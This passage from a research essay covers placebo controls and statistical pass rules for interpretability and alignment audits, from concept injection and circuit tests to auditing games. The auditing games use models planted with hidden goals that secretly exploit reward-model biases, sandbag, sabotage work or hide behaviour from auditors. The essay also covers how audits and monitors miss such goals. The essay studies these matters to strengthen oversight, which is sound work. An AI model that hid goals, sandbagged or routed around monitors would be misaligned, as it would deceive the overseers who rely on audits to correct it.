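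In their main results, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't use swapped activations or noise to test individual explanations. Their coding sessions come closest, but there they test a detection rate over whole transcripts. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) includes a swap test for a different tool, which ranks a list of candidate phrases. The test keeps the candidates fixed, swaps the activation, and checks whether the ranking changes.

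An untrained verbalizer is a useless placebo because it writes nonsense. A verbalizer trained only on Claude's summaries is more informative. On one of Anthropic's tests, a classification task, the Opus 4.6 NLA scored 83% at that stage and 86% after full training, so it reached nearly all of its final score before reconstruction training. Scores on the other four tests also improved with full training, some only modestly.

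A researcher can also use the reconstructor to compare rival accounts. The researcher writes two versions of a description, one saying that the model suspects a test and one saying only that the scenario looks artificial, and compares their reconstruction errors. Equal errors would mean that the NLA provides no basis for choosing between the versions. A difference is harder to interpret, because one wording may simply have been more common in the reconstructor's training data.

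### More than the prompt?

The text-only reader is the most important of the four placebos because a safety team already has the transcript. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used it to test two older tools. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt without further training, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations. The tasks were questions about facts such as a country's currency, and the text-only reader was the same model given the original text and the question.

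| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither tool had a higher average than the text-only reader. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, and answering from the recovered text worked about as well as LIT on most tasks. The tools might still have used information beyond the text, but these tasks couldn't show it. In another experiment, the verbalizer had knowledge that the target model lacked, and it often answered from that knowledge, which is the same weakness as in the Haiku audit.

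Results for natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are mixed. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an essayist's native language. They gave it either the text or an NLA's descriptions of four to eight activations from the text. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question. The information was therefore in the activations, even though the model couldn't easily report it from the text.

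But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a safety team with a stronger model might not need the NLA. The comparison also favors the NLA, because only the NLA had extra training in describing text. A fairer placebo would train a second copy of Qwen on the same summaries, with the text as input instead of the activation.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether an NLA's descriptions reveal something that isn't stated in the text. They showed Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the mistake, and asked a judge to work this out from the NLA's description. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the NLA helped much. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in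 which several tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is discouraging for safety work, where the usual question is why a model did something.

More training isn't a reliable solution. On two of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, scores fell late in training while reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims made the NLA's checkable statements more accurate, but those statements are about the text, so the improvement is weak evidence that its statements about thoughts are true.

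### Concept injection

Asking the model itself avoids the need for a separate verbalizer. Asking the models trained to lie whether they had answered truthfully worked about as well as a probe. But a model can often answer such a question by rereading the conversation, as an outsider would. To test for introspection, researchers need to ask about an internal state that the conversation doesn't reveal.

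Lindsey's concept injection method, first used in late 2025, tests introspection by creating an internal state for the model to report. The researcher builds a vector for a concept such as "bread" and adds it to the model's activations. The prompt explains that the researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half of the trials, then asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. A response is convincing only if it is coherent, names the right concept, and reports the injection before naming the concept. The order matters because a model that had already written about bread could infer the injection from its own text.

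Claude Opus detected the injection about one time in five, according to Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread'* (2026). *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no false alarms for any of the production models in 100 trials without an injection. The actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is too low for luck to explain the difference. According to the paper, the models may have invented many of the other details in their answers, which sometimes included claims of emotional reactions.

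### Why "no injection" is a weak placebo

A trial without an injection removes both the concept and the disturbance caused by adding any large vector. If that disturbance makes a model more likely to say yes, the model will report more injected thoughts without detecting anything. Models also learn in training to deny having mental states, which could keep false alarms at zero even if their introspection is poor. An injection might then produce more reports of injected thoughts by weakening that denial.

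Naming the concept correctly doesn't fully answer this objection, because a vector for "bread" can also make the word "bread" more likely. Combined with a general tendency to answer yes, this could produce a convincing report.

A better placebo keeps the injection but changes the question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) uses questions whose answer is clearly no, such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" If the model starts saying yes to these too, the injection is causing a general bias toward yes.

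Obvious questions can make this test too easy to pass, however. Suppose an injection multiplies the odds of a yes by 20, whatever the question. If the chance of a yes was 0.01%, it rises to only 0.2%, but if it was 5%, it rises to 51%. The bias is the same size in both cases and nearly invisible in the first. The unrelated question should therefore start with about the same chance of a yes as the introspection question, or the researcher should compare changes in log-odds:

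(change for the introspection question) − (change for the unrelated question)

If the injection raises the probability on the introspection question from 5% to 51% and on an unrelated question from 5% to 40%, the log-odds rise by 3.0 and 2.5. That leaves only 0.5 for introspection to explain.

The choice of question made a large difference in *Latent Introspection* (2026):

| Question | Largest change in the probability of "yes" |
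|---|---|
| Obvious yes or no | Under 0.2 points |
| Ambiguous | 8.0 points |
| Clear answer that the model often gets wrong | 25.8 points |
| Introspection | 39.1 points |

The introspection question had the largest change overall, but in several conditions the change was larger for questions that the model often gets wrong. A researcher who compared it only with obvious questions would have concluded that the effect was specific to introspection. *Introspection or entropy?* ran a similar comparison on open models and concluded that the models don't meet its criteria for introspection.

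Other controls change what the question is about. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested 821 concepts with no false alarms, and also asked models whether a different model had received an injection. If a model answers yes to that question too, it isn't reporting on itself. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, which fits the earlier finding that a probe could locate random directions nearly as well as real concepts.

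Asking where a concept was injected, rather than whether one was, removes the bias towards yes. A commenter on *skepticism about introspection in llms* injected a concept into one of five sentences and asked the model which one. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and accuracy increased with model size. The commenter argues that success must involve genuine access to internal states, but the injection might just make the sentence stand out, as a misspelling would. Repeating the same injections but asking which sentence is the strangest would help separate these explanations.

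### Shiller's reproduction

Not every model shows the effect. *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* reports that a search over layers and injection strengths in one of the largest open models found no responses that met Lindsey's full definition. At high strengths the model named the injected concept, but its text was nonsense.

The broadest check so far is Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (2026), published on 4 December with code and data from Eleos AI Research. Shiller reproduced earlier experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. Shiller also examined how correct reports relate to a model's tendency to deny having mental states because it is an AI.

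Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection, which generally weakens the case for introspection. The results don't rule it out, even in open models. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models that only their developers can test in this way, and Shiller argues that researchers with that access now have to show that their models are different. For Claude, the most useful next result would be its detection rate reported alongside its answers to unrelated questions, asked with the same injections and about as likely to get a yes without them.

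## Testing circuits and other causal explanations

Even a correct description of an activation doesn't explain how the model turns that activation into behaviour. To explain this, researchers usually propose a circuit. They treat the network as components joined by edges, and the circuit as a small subset of those edges. Most components are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP layers, which process each word separately.

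The most common test task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Mary and John went out, and John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers cut every edge outside the circuit and check whether the model still prefers "Mary" to "John". They also cut the circuit and check whether the preference disappears. Cutting an edge means replacing the value it passes to the next component. Zero ablation replaces that value with zero, while activation patching replaces it with the value from a run on a different sentence, such as one with other names.

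Intervening on the network rules out some of the confounding that affects probes, but a placebo is still needed. A network often still works if it keeps almost any large set of edges, and gets worse if it loses almost any large set. Researchers also tend to pick a circuit because it did well on intervention tests. And an intervention can put the network into a state that no real input would produce, so the result may not reflect how the network normally works.

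### Random circuits of the same size

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits. Two were positive controls from small networks compiled from known programs. The other four came from trained networks and covered IOI and three other tasks: naming a year later than a given one ("greater-than"), continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier ("induction"), and predicting a variable name in Python documentation ("docstring").

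Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores are unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: every edge in the circuit matters more than edges from random paths added to it.

A more lenient test compares the damage from cutting the circuit with the damage from cutting random circuits of the same size. A circuit passed if cutting it did more damage than cutting at least 96 of 100 random ones. That is the number needed to conclude, at the 5% level, that cutting the circuit does more damage than cutting over 90% of all random circuits of that size.

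| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | More damaging to cut than random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | Not reported |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The IOI and greater-than circuits are clearly not random subsets of the model, since they matched its behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of its edges. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on how well they matched the model. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a circuit passes when the result is nonsignificant, and the study didn't measure the tests' power.

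Beating random circuits may also be too easy a test. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets of edges it was compared with. A circuit for a different task is a harder comparison. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) made this comparison for six tasks in five models. For most tasks, cutting the task's circuit did more damage than cutting a random set of components of the same size and type. But with one method of finding circuits, cutting a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than cutting the circuits for other tasks. With another method, the difference was 5.4 points.

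The circuits for every task consisted largely of the same MLP layers. On average, the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more (0.56, where 1 means identical) than the two methods' circuits for the same task (0.23). Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. A "deception circuit" might therefore contain only components that the model needs for every task, so it should have to outperform circuits for, say, arithmetic and summarizing.

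The random circuits also need to match the real ones in size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared pairs of defensible analyses of the same behaviour. Among circuits of equal size, the two analyses attributed the behaviour to different parts of the network in 27% of pairs, versus 38% for random circuits. When all sizes were pooled, the random circuits looked more stable than the real ones, because very large random circuits touch every component and so always give the same conclusion.

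If an algorithm found the circuit, the test should rerun that algorithm on every null draw. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this by swapping labels within pairs and repeating the whole selection procedure. It also warns that outperforming this null doesn't show that a circuit is minimal or unique.

### Causal scrubbing

Finding a circuit shows where a computation happens, but researchers often also want to claim what each part does. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues) introduced a test for such claims. Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that certain attention heads in IOI pass on only whether the repeated name came first or second. If that is true, replacing their activations with those from any other sentence with the same order should work equally well, even if the names are different.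 The researcher makes such swaps at random, and gives components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis activations from any random sentence. The researcher then checks whether the model still does the task.

If performance falls, the heads were passing on something else the model used, perhaps the name itself. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes using the method to refine explanations of how a small language model does induction and how a model classifies sequences of parentheses.

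A hypothesis that permits few swaps passes easily. At the extreme, the hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters permits no swaps, so performance doesn't change, but it explains nothing. A useful placebo would sort the sentences into random groups of the same sizes and swap activations within those groups. If 99 random groupings all did worse than grouping by name order, the p-value would be 0.01.

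### Waking a dormant pathway

Researchers often want to locate a variable more precisely than a whole component, so they patch a single direction. If **v** is a unit vector, **h** the current activation and **h**′ the activation from another input, the patched activation is

**h** + (**v**·**h**′ − **v**·**h**)**v**

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how patching a subspace of activations can create a signal that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network with input x, three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and output 2h₂ + h₃. The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is always zero, and the third carries the signal.

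Now patch from an input x′ along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third unit altogether. The hidden values become

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is 2(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. The patch has exactly the effect we'd expect if this direction carried the input. In fact, the difference between the inputs came from the unit that does nothing, and the patch used it to switch on the unit that is normally silent.

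Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. They trained two directions to carry the order of the names, one in an MLP layer that seemed to play almost no part in the task and one in the residual stream, the running total of every component's output. The percentages below measure how far patching reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one in the model's output scores. Above 100%, the wrong name scored higher on average.

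| Patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The learned direction, without the part that later weights discard | 14% | 128% |

Removing the part of the MLP-layer direction that can't influence the output by itself eliminates most of the effect. Nearly all of the effect remains when the same is done to the direction found in the residual stream, so the training method can also find a direction that the model uses.

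Researchers disagree about whether the MLP result is an illusion. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues replied that a real representation may well overlap with directions that later weights discard. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the hidden layer of their three-unit network makes the "illusory" direction the real one. Their case against the MLP direction therefore depends partly on other evidence about what that layer does.

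A result is suspicious when one direction has a much larger effect than the whole activation that contains it, as in the first row of the table. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction contributes 47% and the whole contributes −8%, the rest must contribute about −55%. They found that most of the excess in learned directions came from training them to maximize their effect, and that training them to match the network's own effect removed most of it. A large effect from a learned direction is therefore not stronger evidence than a moderate one, and papers should report the effect of patching the whole activation alongside the direction's effect.

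### Maps that fit any network

Causal abstraction compares a network with a complete algorithm. For IOI, the algorithm might have one internal variable, which records the order of the names. An alignment map φ transforms the network's activations so that one part of φ(**h**) should hold this variable. Researchers copy that part from one sentence's run into another's, convert back with φ⁻¹, and check whether the network's answer matches the algorithm's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of matches.

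Researchers usually train φ to maximize this accuracy, so a flexible φ can compute the algorithm itself instead of finding it in the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted φ can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. Roughly, if an activation still identifies the input, φ can recover the input, compute the algorithm's answer, and output an activation that makes the network give that answer.

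This also happened in practice. With a flexible nonlinear map, randomly initialized Pythia models of every size reached 100% accuracy on IOI. The smallest models, which never learn the task, scored lower after training than before it. In another experiment, the flexible map failed on names that weren't in its training data, so testing on new names would have exposed the problem. With linear maps, by contrast, accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task.

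A restricted method can fail on random networks, as it should. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* tested a method that allows φ only to rotate the activations, using BERT and an algorithm for reasoning about sentences with negation:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained network, proposed algorithm | 0.95 |
| Random network, proposed algorithm | 0.39 |
| Trained network, shuffled labels | 0.51 |
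| Trained network, made-up variables | 0.50 |

The write-up describes initializing only a single random network, but the gap is large. It is still a test against obviously wrong algorithms.

A plausible but wrong algorithm is harder to rule out, even for linear maps. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues trained a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether Pythia-1b preferred a singular or a plural verb, a rule that doesn't exist in English. The map had linked a direction that distinguishes gender to an unrelated direction that changes the verb.

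Another of their maps controlled the carried 1 when Llama 3.1 8B added two-digit numbers. Removing the two dimensions the map used lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. Researchers should try the same method on a nonsense rule before claiming to have found a variable for deception this way.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

The methods so far can find something that isn't there, or find something real but miss other explanations that fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied the second problem, called identifiability, in a network small enough to check exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

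One study found 85 circuits in a network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each as a set of logic gates. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, the study found 159 perfect ways to locate them in the network. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another, and choosing the sparsest still left more than one. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, but larger networks had far more.

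Language models have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 for an IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and were both 100% accurate when run alone, but they shared only 96 edges. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Removing either circuit reduced the model's accuracy to about 46%, close to chance for a choice between two names, so each circuit also looks necessary.

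These circuits may be artifacts of the search, which could select from roughly 32,500 edges. Running the same search on a randomly initialized GPT-2 would help to check this. Choosing the circuit that best matches the full model isn't a reliable way to decide between candidates. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found that scores for this match can favour the worse of two circuits of equal size.

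### Two pathways

A small example shows why random nulls can't settle whether a causal explanation is correct. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 1 half the time, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1.

If we keep only A and set B to zero, the output always equals X. The same is true if we keep only B, or both, so three circuits fit perfectly. A circuit with neither unit always outputs 0 and is right half the time. If there are also thousands of irrelevant units, 99 small random circuits would probably all score 50%, and each of the three perfect circuits would get a p-value of 0.01.

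Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates the one with both units, which is the correct description, and leaves a tie between A and B. To break the tie, we can set A ourselves and leave B alone:

| Explanation | Output if we set A to 0 when X = 1 | Output if we set A to 1 when X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 0 | 1 |
| Only B matters | 1 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 |
| What the network does | 1 | 1 |

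Only the explanation with both units predicts both results. Setting A to zero every time wouldn't have been enough, because the output would never have changed and A would have looked irrelevant. The same test on B would have made B look irrelevant too.

Causal scrubbing would also have revealed the mistake. If only A mattered, replacing B with its value from a random input would not change the output. But this replacement would make the output wrong whenever X is 0 and the replacement value is 1, which is a quarter of the time. The choice between replacing values with zeros and with values from other inputs can matter just as much in real models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case where the two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

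A result can therefore beat every random null and still not be the only explanation. Comparison with random circuits tests whether any circuit of that size would do as well, but it can miss a particular alternative that would. Researchers have to look for such a circuit, for example by penalizing overlap as Chen and colleagues did, and then intervene where the two explanations make different predictions.

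How much this matters depends on how a developer wants to use the explanation. If X were a decision to deceive the user, a monitor that read only A would catch every case. But if the developer removed A, the model would still deceive users through B.

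## Setting the pass rule and testing claims that nothing was found

Placebo tests protect researchers from finding something that isn't there, but many safety claims are about absence. A brain scanner that was switched off would pass the dead salmon test because it would find no activity in the fish, but it would also find none in a living person. Anyone who reports that a model has no hidden goal therefore has to show that their method could have found one.

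Testing a claim that nothing was found requires a positive control, usually a model in which another team has planted a goal. It also requires stating the smallest effect worth finding, because no audit can rule out misbehaviour that is rare enough. As Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, the automated part of Anthropic's audits produces about 2,100 transcripts. If a model sabotages its work in 1 of every 1,000 such conversations and the transcripts are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one contains sabotage. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 19%. The chance of detecting sabotage is lower still if reviewers miss some cases or the model behaves better because it suspects a test.

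METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic never said how much misbehaviour would count against its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goals. METR disagreed mainly about the assessment's sensitivity, its ability to find problems. The assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of, so in effect it failed a natural positive control. After Anthropic revised its report, METR (2026) withdrew eight objections but kept the one about sensitivity.

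### Twelve planted goals out of fifteen

Suppose auditors find the planted goal in 12 of 15 test models. The detection rate is 80%, but with so few models the exact 95% interval runs from 52% to 96%. If the true rate were 52%, the probability of 12 or more successes would be 2.5%, and if it were 96%, the probability of 12 or fewer would also be 2.5%. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an automated auditor found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, which gives an even wider interval, from 35% to 93%.

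Now the auditors examine a new model and find nothing. Let s be the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, which they can estimate from harmless models. By Bayes' rule, a clean result multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by

(1 − s)/(1 − f)

If the chance of a hidden goal was 10% beforehand and f is 10%, the results are:

| Detection rate | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit |
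|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.04 | 0.5% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 2.4% |
| 52% | 0.53 | 5.6% |
| 15% | 0.94 | 9.5% |

The last row uses the best rate that auditors achieved with a natural language autoencoder and without training data. If such an audit found nothing, that would barely change how likely anyone thought it was that there was something to find.

Even 15 successes out of 15 would leave a lower limit of 78%. To show with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at least 95%, auditors would need to find 59 planted goals in a row. The 59 models would also have to differ from one another, since reusing one goal and one training method mostly repeats the same test. A bigger assumption is that real hidden goals are as easy to find as planted ones.

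### What auditors found in planted models

The best-known positive control is the blind auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. As in the later audits with natural language autoencoders, the target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had learned about reward-model biases, 52 in all, from invented documents and secretly exploited them. Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. To succeed, a team had to trace one odd habit to these biases and identify more than 90% of them.

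| Team | Access | Found the goal | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | No | Over 70 |

Three successes among four teams don't mean a detection rate of 75%, because all the teams examined the same model, and teams 1 and 2 were a single team until one member found the invented documents in 90 minutes. The game included no harmless model, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate. The three successful teams all found the invented documents in the training data, which outside auditors rarely have. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the biases.

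The follow-up analysis included a good placebo for the SAEs, an ordinary search of the training data. Team 1 had found the documents through one of the features active on a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors". When Marks and colleagues used the same sentence as a search query, one of the documents was the 20th result. The search doesn't use the audited model, so team 1's success is weak evidence that the SAE revealed hidden knowledge. But the SAE also worked on examples of the behaviour itself, such as a recipe with needless chocolate, where the search usually failed.

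Other games have included harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave auditors two models trained to underperform on tests (sandbaggers) and three harmless ones, some with distracting habits such as double negatives. The auditors missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly identified all three harmless models as sandbaggers. When they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Deception probes flagged a real sandbagger but also raised false alarms. Without the harmless models, finding one of the two sandbaggers would have looked like a partial success.

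Treutlein and colleagues tested a light version of Anthropic's own audit on three saboteurs and two harmless models. A researcher working with the automated auditor classified all five correctly, but the auditor's overall scores and report exposed only one saboteur. Finding three out of three saboteurs gives a confidence interval of 29% to 100% for the detection rate. There are ten ways to choose three saboteurs from five models, so even this perfect score has a p-value of 0.10. The saboteurs were not trained to hide, so we can't infer much from the result about models that do hide.

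Detection also depends heavily on how researchers plant the behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and had an automated agent investigate them. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviours from documents describing them. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly against confessing. On these hardest models, 9 of the 12 extra tools scored below ordinary conversation alone. The agent had ten guesses per investigation, and some could match a planted behaviour by luck, so it would be useful to run it on an unmodified Llama and count how many do.

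### Traces left by narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give a reason to think that many planted behaviours are too easy to find. Researchers usually create them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, on a narrow set of examples. Minder and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same random web text and averaged the difference at each of the first five positions:

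**δ** = average of (**h** after fine-tuning − **h** before)

They then translated **δ** into words and used it as a steering vector. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary", although the web text was unrelated to baking. An AI agent with this information and five exchanges with the models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

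The likely cause is overfitting. Every training example was about the same subject, so the model could reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though some models then learned the planted facts less well. Broad training, like that used to turn a model into a chatbot, left few or no traces.

A hidden goal that emerged from broad training would probably leave weaker traces than one planted by narrow training, so a detection rate measured on narrowly trained models may be too high. It could also be too low, because some models with planted goals are trained specifically to defeat auditors. I would want a positive control to include several training methods, with at least one that mixes in plenty of unrelated data.

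### What to fix in advance

A pass rule, set before anyone sees the results, defines what counts as success. Leavitt and Morcos warn that judging visualizations by eye adds "researcher degrees of freedom", the many small choices that let people find what they expect. Preregistration limits these choices by putting the rule in a dated public document. SteerCheck, for example, preregistered a threshold of 0.01, so a p-value of 0.0156 did not count as a pass.

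Here is an invented rule for a deception probe:

| To fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The probe detects lies in customer-service chats better than their wording alone would allow |
| Null families | Labels shuffled within matched pairs, and networks with random weights |
| Statistic | AUROC on new scenarios, at a layer chosen on the training data |
| Threshold | p ≤ 0.05 against both families |
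| Smallest effect worth finding | An AUROC 0.05 above the random networks' average |
| Number of draws | 999 shuffles and 99 networks |
| Failed runs | Count each as a null draw that beat the probe |
| Wording after a pass | "The probe detected lies in these chats better than both null models" |
| Wording after a fail | "We found no evidence that the probe detects more than wording" |
| Wording after an unclear result | "The test was too weak to decide" |

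To distinguish a fail from an unclear result, the team can add to the null data an artificial signal of the smallest size worth finding and count how often the test detects it. If the test detects it less than, say, 80% of the time, a nonsignificant result is unclear. An equivalence test can then show whether any advantage is too small to matter.

How researchers handle failed runs can change whether a probe passes the test. Suppose that 5 of the 99 random networks crash and 2 of the other 94 beat the probe. Dropping the crashed runs gives a p-value of 3/95, or 0.03, while counting them against the probe gives 8/100, or 0.08. Repeating the crashed runs is fine if a hardware fault caused the crashes, but it could bias the result if the cause also affects the networks' scores.

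For a claim that nothing was found, the pass rule must also state the number and type of planted and harmless models and the time allowed for each audit. Taylor and colleagues provide a good example. They counted a model as a sandbagger only if a password raised its score on some test by at least 10 percentage points, with p < 0.05. To win, the auditors had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every harmless model.

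After an audit that finds nothing, a fair statement would be "We found no hidden goal, using a method that found 12 of 15 planted goals and flagged 1 of 10 harmless models". UK AISI suitably limited its claim when it said it had found no instances of research sabotage in three Anthropic models, and added that models could still partly recognise its safety scenarios. If the method misses most of the planted goals, finding nothing is inconclusive, however long the audit took.

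The rule should also list the tests that the developer may not use while improving the model. METR recommends holding back some alignment tests in this way. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes a test, the test becomes less able to detect problems.

### Objections

Requiring 999 null draws for every hunch would hinder exploratory research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes how Lindsey's team at Anthropic follows its curiosity and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. That seems compatible with a pass rule, which is needed only once someone offers a finding as evidence. Until then, researchers can label the finding as exploratory. Marks and colleagues did this with their hypothesis that a model stores information about its own character at the marker that opens its turn, saying that they formed it only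 after seeing the feature that suggested it.

The DeepMind team prefers to judge interpretability by its usefulness. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now works on "proxy tasks", measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and felt that it learned little from better reconstruction scores, whereas practical tasks showed where SAEs did worse than simpler methods. Beating simpler methods on practical tasks is often harder than beating a random baseline, and I think it is the right test for deciding which tools to build.

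But a tool can succeed at a task for the wrong reason. In the team's main example, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from evaluation awareness counted as a success because misbehaviour rose, but side effects like those of the bookshelf vector could have caused the same rise. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* itself says that claims about methods need baselines, and warns that researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy task will overfit to its quirks.

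Some tests take a lot of compute on frontier models. Shuffling labels or randomizing weights takes little, but using 99 random steering vectors requires repeating the whole behavioural test 99 times, and retraining an SAE for each null draw would take far more. A team with a small compute budget can use the minimum of 19 draws. Positive controls are also feasible at this scale, since Treutlein and colleagues made theirs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer without the resources to run any control can still publish the finding as untested.

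Outsiders usually can't run these tests because they lack the weights. METR saw the unredacted risk report and got answers to more than two dozen questions, but it worked under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. An outsider could still write the pass rule, choose which planted and harmless models go into a blind test, and receive every score, while the developer runs the code. This requires some trust in the developer, but less than accepting its summary. Some outside involvement is possible, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

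No placebo is completely inert, as the bookshelf vector also showed. Minder and colleagues had the opposite concern, that a random vector might have almost no effect because later layers don't use it, so they used differences between the activations at random pairs of positions in ordinary chats. Using several placebos with different weaknesses helps. It also helps to decide in advance when to exclude one, because otherwise a team will be tempted to call a placebo flawed only when the result is inconvenient. For example, the team could exclude any control vector that changes evaluation awareness by more than a set amount, regardless of its effect on misbehaviour.

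### Laws and company policies

No law, technical standard or company policy appears to require placebo tests or measured detection rates for interpretability evidence. Anthropic (2025) came close in its pilot sabotage risk report, which included trials with model organisms in its case that the company's models lacked consistent dangerous goals. Anthropic wrote the report partly to rehearse a safety argument that its scaling policy would require for more capable models, including internal and external review. METR's requests for further tests are only recommendations. A developer can therefore report a clean audit without saying how often the same audit finds planted goals.
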